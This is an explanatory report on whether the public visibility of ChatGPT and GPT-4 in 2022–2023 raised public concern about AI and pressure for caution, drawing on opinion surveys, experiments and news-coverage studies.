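# Whether Visible AI Progress in 2023 Produced Public Pressure for Caution

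## What became visible in 2022 and 2023, and what would count as caution

On 30 November 2022, the AI company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed questions and requests in ordinary language, free to the public. On 14 March 2023 it released GPT-4, a stronger model for ChatGPT. Within about a year of ChatGPT's launch, thousands of people had signed a letter asking AI companies to pause, the heads of several of those companies had signed a statement about human extinction, the US Senate had held hearings, worry about AI had risen in American polls, and the British government had hosted the first international summit on AI safety. One possible explanation is that people saw what AI could do, became alarmed, and made governments and companies more careful. If so, releasing a powerful system has a safety benefit that keeping it in the laboratory lacks.

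### Old models, new access

Both products run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. OpenAI had such a model, GPT-3, by 2020, but it was not openly available to the public. OpenAI (2020) offered the GPT-3 family through an application programming interface (API), which lets other firms' software send text to the model and get text back. Customers had to request access, and the company vetted each proposed application before launch. It considered products that let anybody generate any text especially easy to misuse, so it counted open-endedness against an application, and general-purpose chatbots are among the most open-ended products.

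By March 2021 more than 300 applications were running on GPT-3, and the model was producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). People in those years mostly encountered it inside other products, such as the search box on a help page, a tool for summarising customer complaints, or a character in a virtual-reality story. That November OpenAI dropped the waiting list (OpenAI, 2021). For a year before ChatGPT, then, anyone in a supported country willing to open a developer account could type questions to a model of the same family.

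OpenAI made ChatGPT by fine-tuning, or further training, a model from the GPT-3.5 series that had finished its main training in early 2022. According to OpenAI (2022), human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative replies from best to worst, a second model learned to predict the rankings, and OpenAI adjusted the chatbot towards replies that the second model scored highly. The company had already used nearly the same procedure on InstructGPT, which it released in January 2022.

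ChatGPT could not do much more than its predecessors, according to its builders. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, told Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that scores on standard tests hardly differed and that the new model was "more accessible and usable". Jan Leike, who led the team working on making models do what users want, said that developers had had the same basic models for almost a year. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's technology chief, told a16z, a venture capital firm, that it was "fundamentally the same technology". These accounts deserve some skepticism, because Heaven's interviewees used the same point to explain why they had prepared no differently for this release, and Leike also called the helpful, conversational format "amazing progress". But the dates of the API support them. The year 2022 therefore has some evidential value, since developers and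 researchers had models of nearly ChatGPT's ability for most of it and nothing like the events of 2023 followed.

OpenAI did not expect so much attention. Staff ran a betting pool on how many users ChatGPT would have in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to reporting that Willison (2023), a software developer, quoted on his blog. ChatGPT reached a million in five days. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reported an estimate by the bank UBS of 100 million monthly users in January 2023, a level that TikTok had taken about nine months to reach and Instagram two and a half years. This well-known figure is less certain, because UBS relied on a firm that infers web traffic from partial data. In February, Willison (2023) put more trust in a news report that cited two people who knew the figures and put the number at somewhat over 30 million.

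Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023) covered 10,701 US adults between 13 and 19 March 2023 and found that 58% had heard of ChatGPT and 14% had used it. Fourteen per cent of some 260 million adults is about 36 million people, so 100 million users worldwide seems more plausible than Willison thought, though several weeks of growth separate the figures. More importantly, about three Americans had only heard of ChatGPT for every one who had tried it, and 42% had heard nothing at all. Roughly eight in ten people with a postgraduate degree knew of it, against 41% of those with a high school education or less. Journalists and legislative staff come mostly from the more educated group, so officials may have been hearing about ChatGPT often well before most voters were. In early 2025, Pew found that a fifth of US adults had still heard nothing about it.

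*OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023) described GPT-4 as a large improvement that kept some of the old faults. OpenAI reported that it scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. But fewer people could try GPT-4, because OpenAI gave access to subscribers, who paid $20 a month and had a cap on their use, and put developers on a waiting list. OpenAI also conceded that the difference from GPT-3.5 could be subtle in casual conversation. Most people can only have learned of GPT-4's strength by reading about it.

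Visible progress means gains in AI capability that people outside the field can see or try. ChatGPT let millions of people try gains that had been building up since 2020. GPT-4 brought new gains, which the public learned about through its exam results.

### November 2022 to November 2023

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI launched ChatGPT.
- January 2023: Microsoft announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI.
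- February 2023: Microsoft brought ChatGPT to its Bing search engine, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT's wild first year*.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4.
- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, dated its pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023).
- 29 March 2023: The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and hundreds of others signed it, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.
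- 16 May 2023: A US Senate subcommittee held the hearing on record as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023).
- 30 May 2023: The extinction statement came out with the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).
- 21 July 2023: Seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, the subject of AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023).
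- 12 September 2023: The Senate held two subcommittee hearings on AI, and Miller (2023), in *Transcript*, published the record of one.
- 13 September 2023: Senators hosted the first "AI Insight Forum".
- 30 October 2023: President Biden issued an order on AI safety, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023).
- 1–2 November 2023: Governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first international AI safety summit.

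### Five links

The story of fright leading to care contains five separate claims, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

1. Visible capability to attention. This link holds if awareness, news coverage and use jumped after the releases and had stayed low while the same models sat behind an API. It breaks if attention was already climbing at the same pace.

2. Attention to concern. People can notice a technology and shrug. In December 2022 Pew asked Americans who had heard of AI programs that write news articles what they made of them, and in Pew Research Center's *How Americans view emerging uses of artificial intelligence* only 16% called them a major advance for the news media, while 45% saw no advance at all. Good evidence for the link would be a rise in worry among people who had seen or used the new systems that similar people without that exposure did not share. If worry rose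 just as much among people who had barely heard of ChatGPT, or if users turned out calmer than non-users, the sight of the capability was probably not what frightened anyone.

3. Concern to organised demand. Here one would look for petitions, campaign groups and candidates drawing signatures, money or votes from the newly worried. The link fails if the demands came from people who had held the same views for a decade and had simply found an audience.

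4. Demand to government action. Officials rarely admit to acting under pressure and often claim to be answering the public, so their speeches settle little. Drafting dates are better evidence, along with any match between what campaigners asked for and what the rule requires. A law already in draft before anyone demanded it counts against the link, unless the demand changed its content.

5. Demand or law to developers' conduct. The evidence needed is a delay, a withheld release or some other sacrifice that the developer would not have made for its own reasons. Business as usual breaks the link, and so does acceleration.

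Visible progress could also accelerate AI development, because it has effects other than alarm. By March 2023, Heaven was describing a gold rush around language models, with companies and investors worldwide joining in. The same demonstration can frighten a voter and excite an investor, so a test of whether visible progress leads to caution has to count both reactions.

### Concern, salience, pressure and caution

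Much of the confusion about 2023 comes from treating any sign of worry as a sign of restraint, when worry shows only which way opinion leans. The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, according to figures cited in America's New Majority Project's *Concerns About Artificial Intelligence on the Rise*.

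Salience is how much an issue matters to someone relative to other issues. A voter among that 52% might pick her senator based on grocery prices and never look up what either candidate thinks about AI. She is concerned about AI, but the issue has almost no salience for her. A politician who looks only at the concern figure will overestimate the risk of losing her vote by ignoring AI.

Public pressure is public concern combined with demands that officials or companies have a reason to heed. In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, filed a complaint asking the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to investigate OpenAI and suspend sales of large language models (Murray, 2023). The complaint made a specific demand to a body with legal powers, but it would be public pressure in the full sense only if a bloc of voters supported it and was ready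 to punish inaction.

Caution is a change in conduct that requires giving something up, such as delayed training, a withheld release or a binding rule. The voluntary commitments of July 2023 do not qualify on their own, since a company gives up nothing until it keeps a promise at a loss. GPT-4 is a better example. OpenAI spent six months before release making the model more accurate and more likely to refuse dangerous requests. This work also improved the product, but a company that holds back a saleable model for half a year gives up revenue. GPT-4 came out in mid-March 2023, so the work began around September 2022, before the public had seen ChatGPT, and public alarm cannot have prompted it. Companies can be cautious without public pressure, so finding caution in 2023 does not show that pressure caused it.

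### Why the order of events is not enough

Everything on a timeline that starts on 30 November 2022 follows ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT caused it. The claim that ChatGPT produced the Senate hearings means that if OpenAI had held the chatbot back for, say, a year, senators would have held no hearings, held them later, or asked about other things. Nobody can observe that alternative, but it came close to happening. Willison (2025) quoted a *Forbes* report that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in the autumn of 2022 and reversed course in November, after its preferred alternatives failed to catch on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had set off a boom. The news story that Willison had relayed in February 2023 gave the main motive as fear that other companies would upstage OpenAI. If that fear was justified, another company would have released a chatbot during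 that year even if OpenAI had not.

Three rival explanations need testing against visible progress: warnings by experts, policy work already under way, and a general trend.

Experts had been warning about advanced AI for years. The pause letter's footnotes list Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) and a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the dangers of large language models. One possible explanation is that warnings from well-known scientists alarmed the public, and would have done so without the chatbots. But the releases influenced the experts too. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist who signed the letter on its first day, told Murray that systems like GPT-4 seemed to be "closing in rapidly" on general human ability. If ChatGPT and GPT-4 alarmed scientists, and the scientists alarmed everyone else, then the warnings were part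 of how the releases caused public alarm. They are a competing explanation only to the extent that the scientists would have spoken as loudly, and found as many listeners, without the releases.

Governments had begun working on AI policy before ChatGPT drew public attention to it. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) notes that the July commitments came six months after the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency, released a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. The framework came out within about two months of ChatGPT's launch, too soon for the chatbot to have prompted it. Proskauer, a law firm, traced the October executive order partly to the White House's earlier "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", and the European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021. But the executive order was still being written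 in the summer of 2023, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* said the administration was developing one. Public attention may therefore have changed the speed or contents of work that it did not start, and only a comparison of drafts from before and after the launch can show how much.

The third possibility is that worry, coverage and rule-making were already rising and would have kept rising without ChatGPT. Visible progress began before its launch. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reports that the company's image generator, DALL·E 2, went from 200 invited testers in the spring of 2022 to more than 1.5 million users that September. Unease also came earlier, as Pew had found by 2021 that Americans leaned more toward concern than excitement about AI. If a general trend was responsible,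 growth should have continued at about its earlier pace after November 2022, whereas an effect of ChatGPT should appear as a change in that pace soon after the launch. Even a clear change would not show whether it was caused by the chatbot or by the people warning about it.

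## How far public opinion moved after ChatGPT

Americans grew much more worried about AI during 2023, by more than polling error can explain, and so did people in most other countries with comparable surveys. Measuring this change requires asking comparable people the same question before and after, but most AI polls from 2023 have no earlier poll to compare with. Among the few that do, Pew's has the largest American samples.

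### Pew's three readings

Pew Research Center asked US adults three times whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *AI and Human Enhancement* reports the first survey, conducted from 1 to 7 November 2021. *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023) reports the second, from 12 to 18 December 2022. *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* reports the third, from 31 July to 6 August 2023. The age figures below come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

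| | Nov 2021 | Dec 2022 | Jul–Aug 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People surveyed | 10,260 | 11,004 | 11,201 |
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 46% | 36% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% |
| *More concerned, by age:* | | | |
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% |

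Concern rose by one point in the thirteen months to December 2022 and by fourteen points in the next seven and a half months, which does not look like a steady upward trend. The December survey began twelve days after ChatGPT's launch, when the chatbot already had more than a million users, yet concern had barely moved. Most of the increase came between mid-December 2022 and the end of July 2023, a period that included the release of GPT-4, the pause letter, the extinction statement and the first Senate hearing.

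Enthusiasm had started to cool earlier. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18% to 15% between the first two survey rounds, and from 25% to 19% among adults under 30. The national drop is about twice what sampling error could explain, though part of it may come from a change in the question's wording. A footnote in Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) shows that the 2021 question asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", and that "computer programs" had been dropped by December 2022.

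Most of the 2023 increase matches a ten-point fall in the "equally concerned and excited" group. The excited group shrank by five points (the sums are off by a point because of rounding and people who gave no answer). Pew asked whether people felt more concerned or more excited, and in December 2022 nearly half the country felt both equally. A small extra worry could have moved many of them to "more concerned". The fourteen-point increase measures how many people switched to that answer, which they could have done without becoming very afraid.

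Opinion moved by a similar amount in every age group, from 13 points among the youngest adults to 16 among those over 50. The 2022 sample had only 930 people under 30, with a margin of error of 4.3 points, so the difference between 13 and 16 is too small to mean much. Young adults were less worried than older adults before ChatGPT and were still less worried in the summer of 2023.

Concern also rose both among people who had heard a lot about AI, from 31% to 47%, and among those who had heard only a little, by 19 points to 58%. The group that had heard a lot grew from 26% to 33% of adults over the same months. Because that group was less worried, its growth alone would have lowered the national level of concern.

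### Could chance explain fourteen points?

Pew interviewed about 11,000 of the country's roughly 260 million adults each time, so the results of two rounds would differ somewhat even if nobody had changed their mind. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection, the standard error of a percentage is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving the answer and n is the number of people asked.

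- December 2022: √(0.38 × 0.62 / 11,004) = 0.0046, or 0.46 percentage points.
- Summer 2023: √(0.52 × 0.48 / 11,201) = 0.0047, or 0.47 points.
- The change between them: √(0.46² + 0.47²) = 0.66 points. The errors add as squares because two independent samples will sometimes err in the same direction and sometimes in opposite ones.

This is too small, because Pew's sample is not a simple random one. Some groups answer surveys less often than others, so Pew corrects for this by weighting, or counting some people's answers more heavily. Adults under 30 made up 8% of the December 2022 respondents but are about a fifth of the adult population, so a typical young respondent has to count as more than two people. When a few people's answers count heavily, the results depend more on who happened to respond.

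The design effect measures the loss of precision as the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would have. Readers can calculate it from Pew's published margin of error. For a 50% answer from 11,004 people, a simple random sample would have a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.25 / 11,004), or 0.93 points. Pew gives 1.4 points, which is about 1.5 times as large. Variance is the square of the standard error, so the design effect is about 1.5², or 2.25. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2023) gives the same 1.4-point margin for the 2023 round, which implies a design effect of about 2.3. In each round, some 11,000 weighted interviews gave about as much precision as 4,900 from a simple random sample.

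Multiplying 0.66 by 1.5 gives a standard error of 1.0 point for the change. The observed 14-point change is therefore about fourteen standard errors. Chance alone would produce a change of more than four standard errors less than once in ten thousand tries. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 12 to 16 points. Pew publishes whole percentages, so the unrounded change could be nearer 13 points than 14, but the conclusion would be the same.

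The calculation is also conservative because it treats the two samples as separate sets of people, when most people were in both. Pew draws on a standing panel and invited all its active members both times. Only 571 of the people it invited in the summer of 2023 had joined that spring, and about 1,440 panelists had not completed the December survey. Even if all of them took part in the summer, at least 9,100 of the 11,201 people in the 2023 sample had answered the question before. People who worry in one round tend to worry in the next, so the same quirks of selection affect both results and largely cancel in the difference between them. The overlap also means that most of the rise came from people changing their answers, which two fresh samples could not have shown.

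Sampling error does not include the error that arises when people who respond to a poll differ from those who don't. Pew's 2023 survey had a cumulative response rate of 3%, which combines the shares of people who answered the recruitment survey, agreed to join, stayed active and then took the 2023 survey. The other 97% may feel differently about AI, and weighting by age, education and party would not fully correct for that. But the rate was 4% in December 2022, so much the same sort of people were missing both times. Their absence could make the 52% figure wrong by several points but barely affect the 14-point rise.

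### Harm, general intelligence and prison releases

Other researchers asked about different things, with smaller samples and longer gaps.

For its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, the Sentience Institute, a non-profit that studies the possibility of AI systems with feelings, asked 1,232 US adults 86 questions in November and December 2021. It asked a separate sample of 1,169 the same questions between April and June 2023 (Sentience Institute, *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT*). Respondents in 2023 saw AI as significantly more of a threat than those in 2021 did. They also felt more moral concern for AI systems and were readier to see them as having minds (Pauketat, Ladak and Manoli, 2024). The rise in perceived threat is in the same direction as Pew's result, but the sizes of the two changes are hard to compare, since a respondent can feel more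 threatened by AI and still be mostly excited about it.

The AIMS figure most often quoted on this subject is that 71% of Americans supported regulation that slows AI development. Pauketat and colleagues asked that question only in a supplementary survey of 1,099 people in June and July 2023, so there is no 2021 figure to compare it with, and support may already have been that high. Polls on the pause letter's proposal also lack an earlier figure, because there was no such letter before 2023. AIMS did find a significant rise between 2021 and 2023 in support for banning technologies related to AI sentience. This is closer to a change in policy opinion, although few legislators were considering such a ban.

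Jason Jones and Steven Skiena of Stony Brook University surveyed nearly 500 American adults in March 2021 and nearly 500 others in April 2023 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they described as a computer system able to perform any intellectual task a human can. Their paper, *Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence*, covers three statements: that people could build such a system, that they should, and that it should have the same rights as a human being. By 2023 respondents believed more strongly that AGI was possible and objected more strongly to giving it human rights. Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) reports no statistically significant change in views on whether anyone should build it, with respondents weakly in favour both times.

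This result counts against the idea that seeing AI's capabilities makes people want it stopped. A month after GPT-4 and a few weeks after the pause letter, the Americans surveyed were more convinced that AGI was achievable, but their desire to prevent it had not detectably grown. The evidence is weak, however. With 500 people in each round, the study could not reliably distinguish a change of less than about six points from noise, even on a yes-or-no question. Google also closed the service that supplied the 2021 sample, and the researchers moved to Prolific, where people sign up to take studies for money. If Prolific's users like technology more than Google's random web visitors did, the switch could have hidden a real rise in opposition to AGI. It could equally have created some of the apparent rise in belief that AGI is possible.

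A Swiss study has a cleaner design. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed 1,514 people between 20 January and 12 February 2022 and 1,488 between 26 July and 22 August 2023. The same polling company ran both rounds, with quotas for age, gender and language region, and weighted the results by education and political orientation as well. Respondents rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions:

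- spotting fake news on a social network
- setting an insurance premium
- granting a loan
- diagnosing a patient
- choosing whom to interview for a job
- ending a patient's therapy
- releasing a prisoner

Averaged over the seven decisions, the share of people answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9% to 30.1%, and the share answering "definitely acceptable" fell from 13.1% to 10.5%. Baumann and colleagues also asked who should make each decision. The share choosing a human with no AI involvement rose from 18.0% to 25.5%, mainly because fewer people chose to let an AI decide under human supervision. Most people in both rounds preferred some mixture of human and machine.

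None of the seven decisions is a typical chatbot task like drafting an email, and the survey's introduction described AI through examples such as Alexa, self-driving cars and facial recognition. So the Swiss had become warier of uses of AI that ChatGPT had not directly changed. The American decline was even across age groups, but the Swiss decline varied by education and gender. The views of people with university degrees stayed roughly the same, while people with less education became more critical. Women's acceptance fell significantly in five scenarios and men's in one.

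The Swiss and AIMS comparisons take their "before" readings from the winter of 2021–22. On their own, they cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT's first eight months from that of the year before, which included the release of image generators such as Stable Diffusion and a Google engineer's widely reported claim that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. Pew's comparison does not have this limitation, and its flat result for December 2022 makes ChatGPT's first eight months the more likely source of the change, at least for Americans.

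### Was the American jump typical?

The polling company Ipsos has the broadest before-and-after comparison. *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022) surveyed 19,504 people in 28 countries in November and December 2021, and *Global Views on A.I. 2023* (2023) surveyed 22,816 people in 31 countries between 26 May and 9 June 2023. Both times, Ipsos asked people whether they agreed that products and services using AI made them nervous, and whether such products had more benefits than drawbacks.

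The average share who felt nervous rose from 39% to 52%, and Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) repeats this 13-point rise. But the second survey dropped China, Russia and Saudi Arabia and added countries such as Ireland, New Zealand and Thailand. Ipsos (2023) reports an average rise of 12 points across the 24 countries it counts as present in both surveys.

The share of Americans nervous about AI rose 11 percentage points, from 52% to 63%. Calculated from the published figures, this was the fourteenth-largest increase among the 25 countries in both reports, just below the average. The table shows a selection of countries.

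| | Nervous, 2021 | Nervous, 2023 | Change in points | More benefits than drawbacks, 2021 | More benefits than drawbacks, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy | 26% | 50% | +24 | 50% | 55% |
| France | 32% | 52% | +20 | 31% | 37% |
| Australia | 51% | 69% | +18 | 37% | 40% |
| Great Britain | 50% | 65% | +15 | 38% | 46% |
| Canada | 49% | 63% | +14 | 32% | 38% |
| United States | 52% | 63% | +11 | 35% | 37% |
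| Germany | 37% | 46% | +9 | 37% | 42% |
| Japan | 20% | 23% | +3 | 42% | 52% |
| South Africa | 52% | 53% | +1 | 57% | 59% |

So the American change was ordinary, but Americans were already among the most nervous people in the survey in 2021, level with South Africans and one point behind Indians. Italians began at half the American figure and moved more than twice as far. Senate hearings, American party politics and other factors peculiar to the United States are therefore weak explanations for the shift, because nervousness rose by as much or more in countries without them. Ipsos's 2026 report, as relayed by the Social Science Research Council, describes the change between these two rounds as "a sudden movement" that later years did not repeat.

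The country figures are rough. Ipsos surveyed about 700 people per country on average, so a change of less than five points could be noise, and opinion in Japan and South Africa may not have changed. Its respondents were under 75 and nearly all online, and in many poorer countries they were more urban and better educated than the general population. Unfortunately, the 2023 round left out China, America's main rival in AI, where only 30% of respondents had been nervous in 2021.

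The last two columns complicate the idea that the public turned against AI. In every country listed, the share of people who thought AI products did more good than harm rose along with the share who felt nervous. In Britain, the first rose by eight points and the second by fifteen. Across the countries Ipsos could compare, the share who saw more good than harm rose by an average of three points. Pew could not have detected this pattern, because it asked people which feeling was stronger. Someone who became both more impressed and more uneasy in 2023 would have told Ipsos both things, but might have told Pew only that she was more concerned than excited.

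### What people were worried about

Pew and Ipsos asked about AI in daily life and in products. In 2021, people who told Pew they were more concerned than excited gave reasons that included lost jobs, surveillance and hacking, and a lack of human connection, according to NPR's *Here's how Americans view facial recognition and driverless cars* (2022). A clerk who expects a chatbot to replace her and a researcher who expects AI to escape human control would both count as "more concerned than excited", but only the researcher has a clear reason to want to delay the training of frontier models. The clerk might prefer a law on layoffs.

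Opinions about particular uses of AI in 2023 were also more divided than the headline figure suggests. In the Pew survey that found 52% mostly concerned, 53% thought AI did more to hurt than help people keep their information private, but 49% thought it did more to help people find products they wanted, while 15% thought it did more to hurt. For each of the eight uses listed, between 35% and 49% were not sure. There is also little sign that the worry came with greater knowledge. Morning Consult (2023) found that 47% of American adults had heard of AI and knew a little about it, the same share as in 2021.

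Few surveys have repeatedly asked about the more powerful systems that worry safety researchers. Baumann and colleagues told their Swiss respondents to disregard machines that surpass human intelligence, which they called unrealistic, so their results don't cover such systems. Ipsos asks people each year to predict events in the year ahead, and an average of 27% across 34 countries thought a rogue AI program was likely to cause problems around the world in 2023. The World Economic Forum (2023) noted that this was virtually unchanged from the year before, which suggests that this fear was not already rising. The main before-and-after evidence on advanced AI therefore comes from the AIMS questions and the Jones and Skiena item on building AGI, and answers to them did not move in the same direction.

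The one-off questions about advanced AI produced large majorities. Besides the 71% for slowing AI down, the Sentience Institute found that 63% of Americans would ban AI smarter than humans. But respondents don't lose a useful product or a pay rise by telling a pollster that AI should slow down. Some of the same organisation's other results suggest that people held these ideas loosely. Its median respondent expected AI with general intelligence within two years and superintelligence within five, and 71% agreed that sentient AIs "deserve to be treated with respect", while 69% wanted to ban their development. Those last two positions are compatible, but probably few respondents had thought about either before a pollster asked. The 71% for slower development therefore measures concern, but not how much the issue mattered to people.

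## Whether use, news coverage or warnings caused the shift in opinion

A product release can make people worry about AI in at least three ways. They may try the product and find it unsettling, read or watch news about it, or hear a prominent person warn that AI is dangerous. If using ChatGPT alarmed people in 2023, public access to AI creates concern directly, but if a scientist's warning alarmed them, they might have reacted in much the same way without a chatbot to try.

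If use caused the shift, concern should have risen most among users, and people randomly assigned to use a chatbot should become more worried than people who are not. If news caused it, coverage should have become more frequent or more alarming, and people who followed it closely should have changed their minds the most. If warnings caused it, reading one should make people more worried, mainly about the dangers it describes, and concern should have started rising around the time of the pause letter in late March 2023. The effects of news and warnings are hard to separate because nearly everyone who heard a warning heard it through the news.

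### Trying ChatGPT made people calmer

Comparing users with non-users is a poor test, because people who like technology are more likely to try a chatbot. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, avoided this problem by choosing at random who would use ChatGPT. In late July 2023 they gave 1,041 working-age British adults three tasks: improving a rude and badly spelled email about a dispute at work, weighing up two essays for and against a universal basic income, and answering questions about a difficult text. They encouraged 504 people to use ChatGPT and told 537 not to. The survey took about 28 minutes, and everyone answered the same questions about AI after the tasks.

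| Statement | Agreed, without ChatGPT | Difference in the ChatGPT group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | −10.2 points |
| The government should limit the use of some forms of AI | 66.6% | −8.3 points |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | +8.8 points |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | +7.5 points |
| AI, software or a robot will replace my job | 19.1% | −2.7 points (could be chance) |
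| I will lose my job through weak technology skills | 9.2% | +0.2 points (could be chance) |

The researchers had publicly predicted the opposite, that using ChatGPT would make people more negative about AI and more afraid for their jobs. Half an hour with ChatGPT seems to have made people less keen on restricting AI. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in the first row runs from about 4 to 16 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain but its direction is fairly clear. Users also became more supportive of government retraining schemes and placed themselves slightly further to the left.

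All the participants already had ChatGPT accounts, because the researchers could not build the chatbot into the survey. Almost a quarter said they never used it, and only 30% used it weekly. Haslberger and colleagues argue that a first encounter would have had a stronger effect. That may be true of people curious enough to sign up, but the experiment cannot show how people who had avoided ChatGPT out of suspicion would have reacted. About two-thirds of the sample were men, and nearly four-fifths had degrees. The tasks also showed ChatGPT being useful, and a demonstration of it writing a convincing scam might have had a different effect. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* points out that fear for one's own job could also grow as companies adopt these tools.

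Evidence from Denmark covers a longer period, though it concerns only AI in healthcare. Researchers asked 5,899 adults in spring 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and again in 2024 whether the benefits of using AI in healthcare outweighed the risks. By 2024 a fifth of them had tried ChatGPT. Among people who had been unsure in 2022, 29% of those who tried it came to think the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 14% of those who did not. Among people who already had an opinion, trying ChatGPT had no detectable effect on whether they moved towards benefits or risks, although it made them less likely to become unsure.

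People in the Danish study chose whether to use ChatGPT, and those who used it were already keener on AI before it came out. In 2022, 62% of the eventual users saw mainly benefits in healthcare AI, against 35% of the others. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and diabetes (about half the sample had it), but they could not adjust for everything that makes someone try a chatbot. The sample as a whole became more sceptical between the two surveys. The share seeing mainly benefits fell from 40% to 35%, and the share seeing mainly risks doubled to 6.7%. Both users and non-users became more sceptical, though users less so, which means something other than personal use was making Danes warier. Someone can also welcome software that reads X-rays and still dislike chatbots, so these figures are weak evidence about general concern.

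### Watching a demonstration

Most people don't use a new model in its first weeks, but they may see a video of it. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll* surveyed 1,089 registered American voters on 18 May 2024, shortly after OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations. After the pollsters showed them videos of OpenAI's live demonstrations, 57% said they were worried and 24% excited.

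The videos can't be credited with all of that worry, because the institute reported no comparison group that had not watched them. Nine months earlier, Pew had found 52% of Americans more concerned than excited about AI without showing them any videos, so many of these voters would probably have said they were worried anyway. The pollsters also told respondents that OpenAI had disbanded its long-term safety team and that the team's departing head had complained of a lack of resources. People who heard this before answering may have been reacting to the company's conduct as much as to the model. The AI Policy Institute is a campaign group that uses polling to press lawmakers to regulate AI, so it has a reason to choose questions likely to reveal worry.

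In the same poll, only 40% of the voters found the demonstrations more impressive than they had expected, while 38% found them less impressive. Since 57% were worried, at least 17% of the sample must have been worried without finding the demonstrations more impressive than expected. Their concern did not depend on learning that AI was more capable than they had thought.

### More news, and more alarming news

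News coverage of AI rose sharply after ChatGPT's launch. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 popular, free English-language news sites in the United States, Britain and India. The monthly average rose from 132 articles in the six months before the launch to 842 in the six months after it. The researchers found the articles through Google's search engine, which may favour recent pages, so the true increase could be smaller.

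The articles also became more alarming. The researchers used software to label what each sentence about AI described, such as a warning or a risky situation. The share of articles with at least one label related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warnings became three times as common relative to other labels. Two people then read 400 of the danger-related sentences and judged that AI itself was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. Many of the new dangers were practical, such as fraud and cheating in exams, but vague references to AI as a threat also roughly doubled.

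The volume of coverage probably mattered more than its tone. On these figures, the sites published about 50 articles a month that mentioned danger before the launch and about 377 afterwards. If the share of AI articles mentioning danger had stayed at 37.7%, the later figure would still have been 317, so roughly four-fifths of the increase came from growth in AI coverage overall. A reader who saw one such article a month in 2022 might have seen seven or eight a month in the spring of 2023.

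Ryazanov and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's opinion changed as a result. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, attempted this in the Netherlands by questioning the same people repeatedly about ChatGPT and analysing the news they were likely to have read. They used four survey rounds between January and October 2023, with 1,212 people in the first and 750 in the last, and 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from Dutch newspapers and news sites. A language model rated each sentence that mentioned ChatGPT as negative, neutral or positive. For each person, the researchers then calculated

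exposure to tone = sum over outlets of (days per week reading the outlet × its number of ChatGPT articles × their average tone),

using articles from the four weeks before each survey round. Someone who read a gloomy newspaper every day would have a strongly negative score, and someone who read no news would score zero.

Neither the news nor the public became steadily more negative over those ten months. The average tone of the articles stayed about the same, and the proportion of negative sentences fell slightly. People who read more about ChatGPT heard of it sooner. Among those who had not yet heard of it, the model predicted that 54% of heavier readers would do so by the next round, compared with 45% of lighter readers. But people exposed to more negative coverage did not become detectably more negative about ChatGPT's effect on society.

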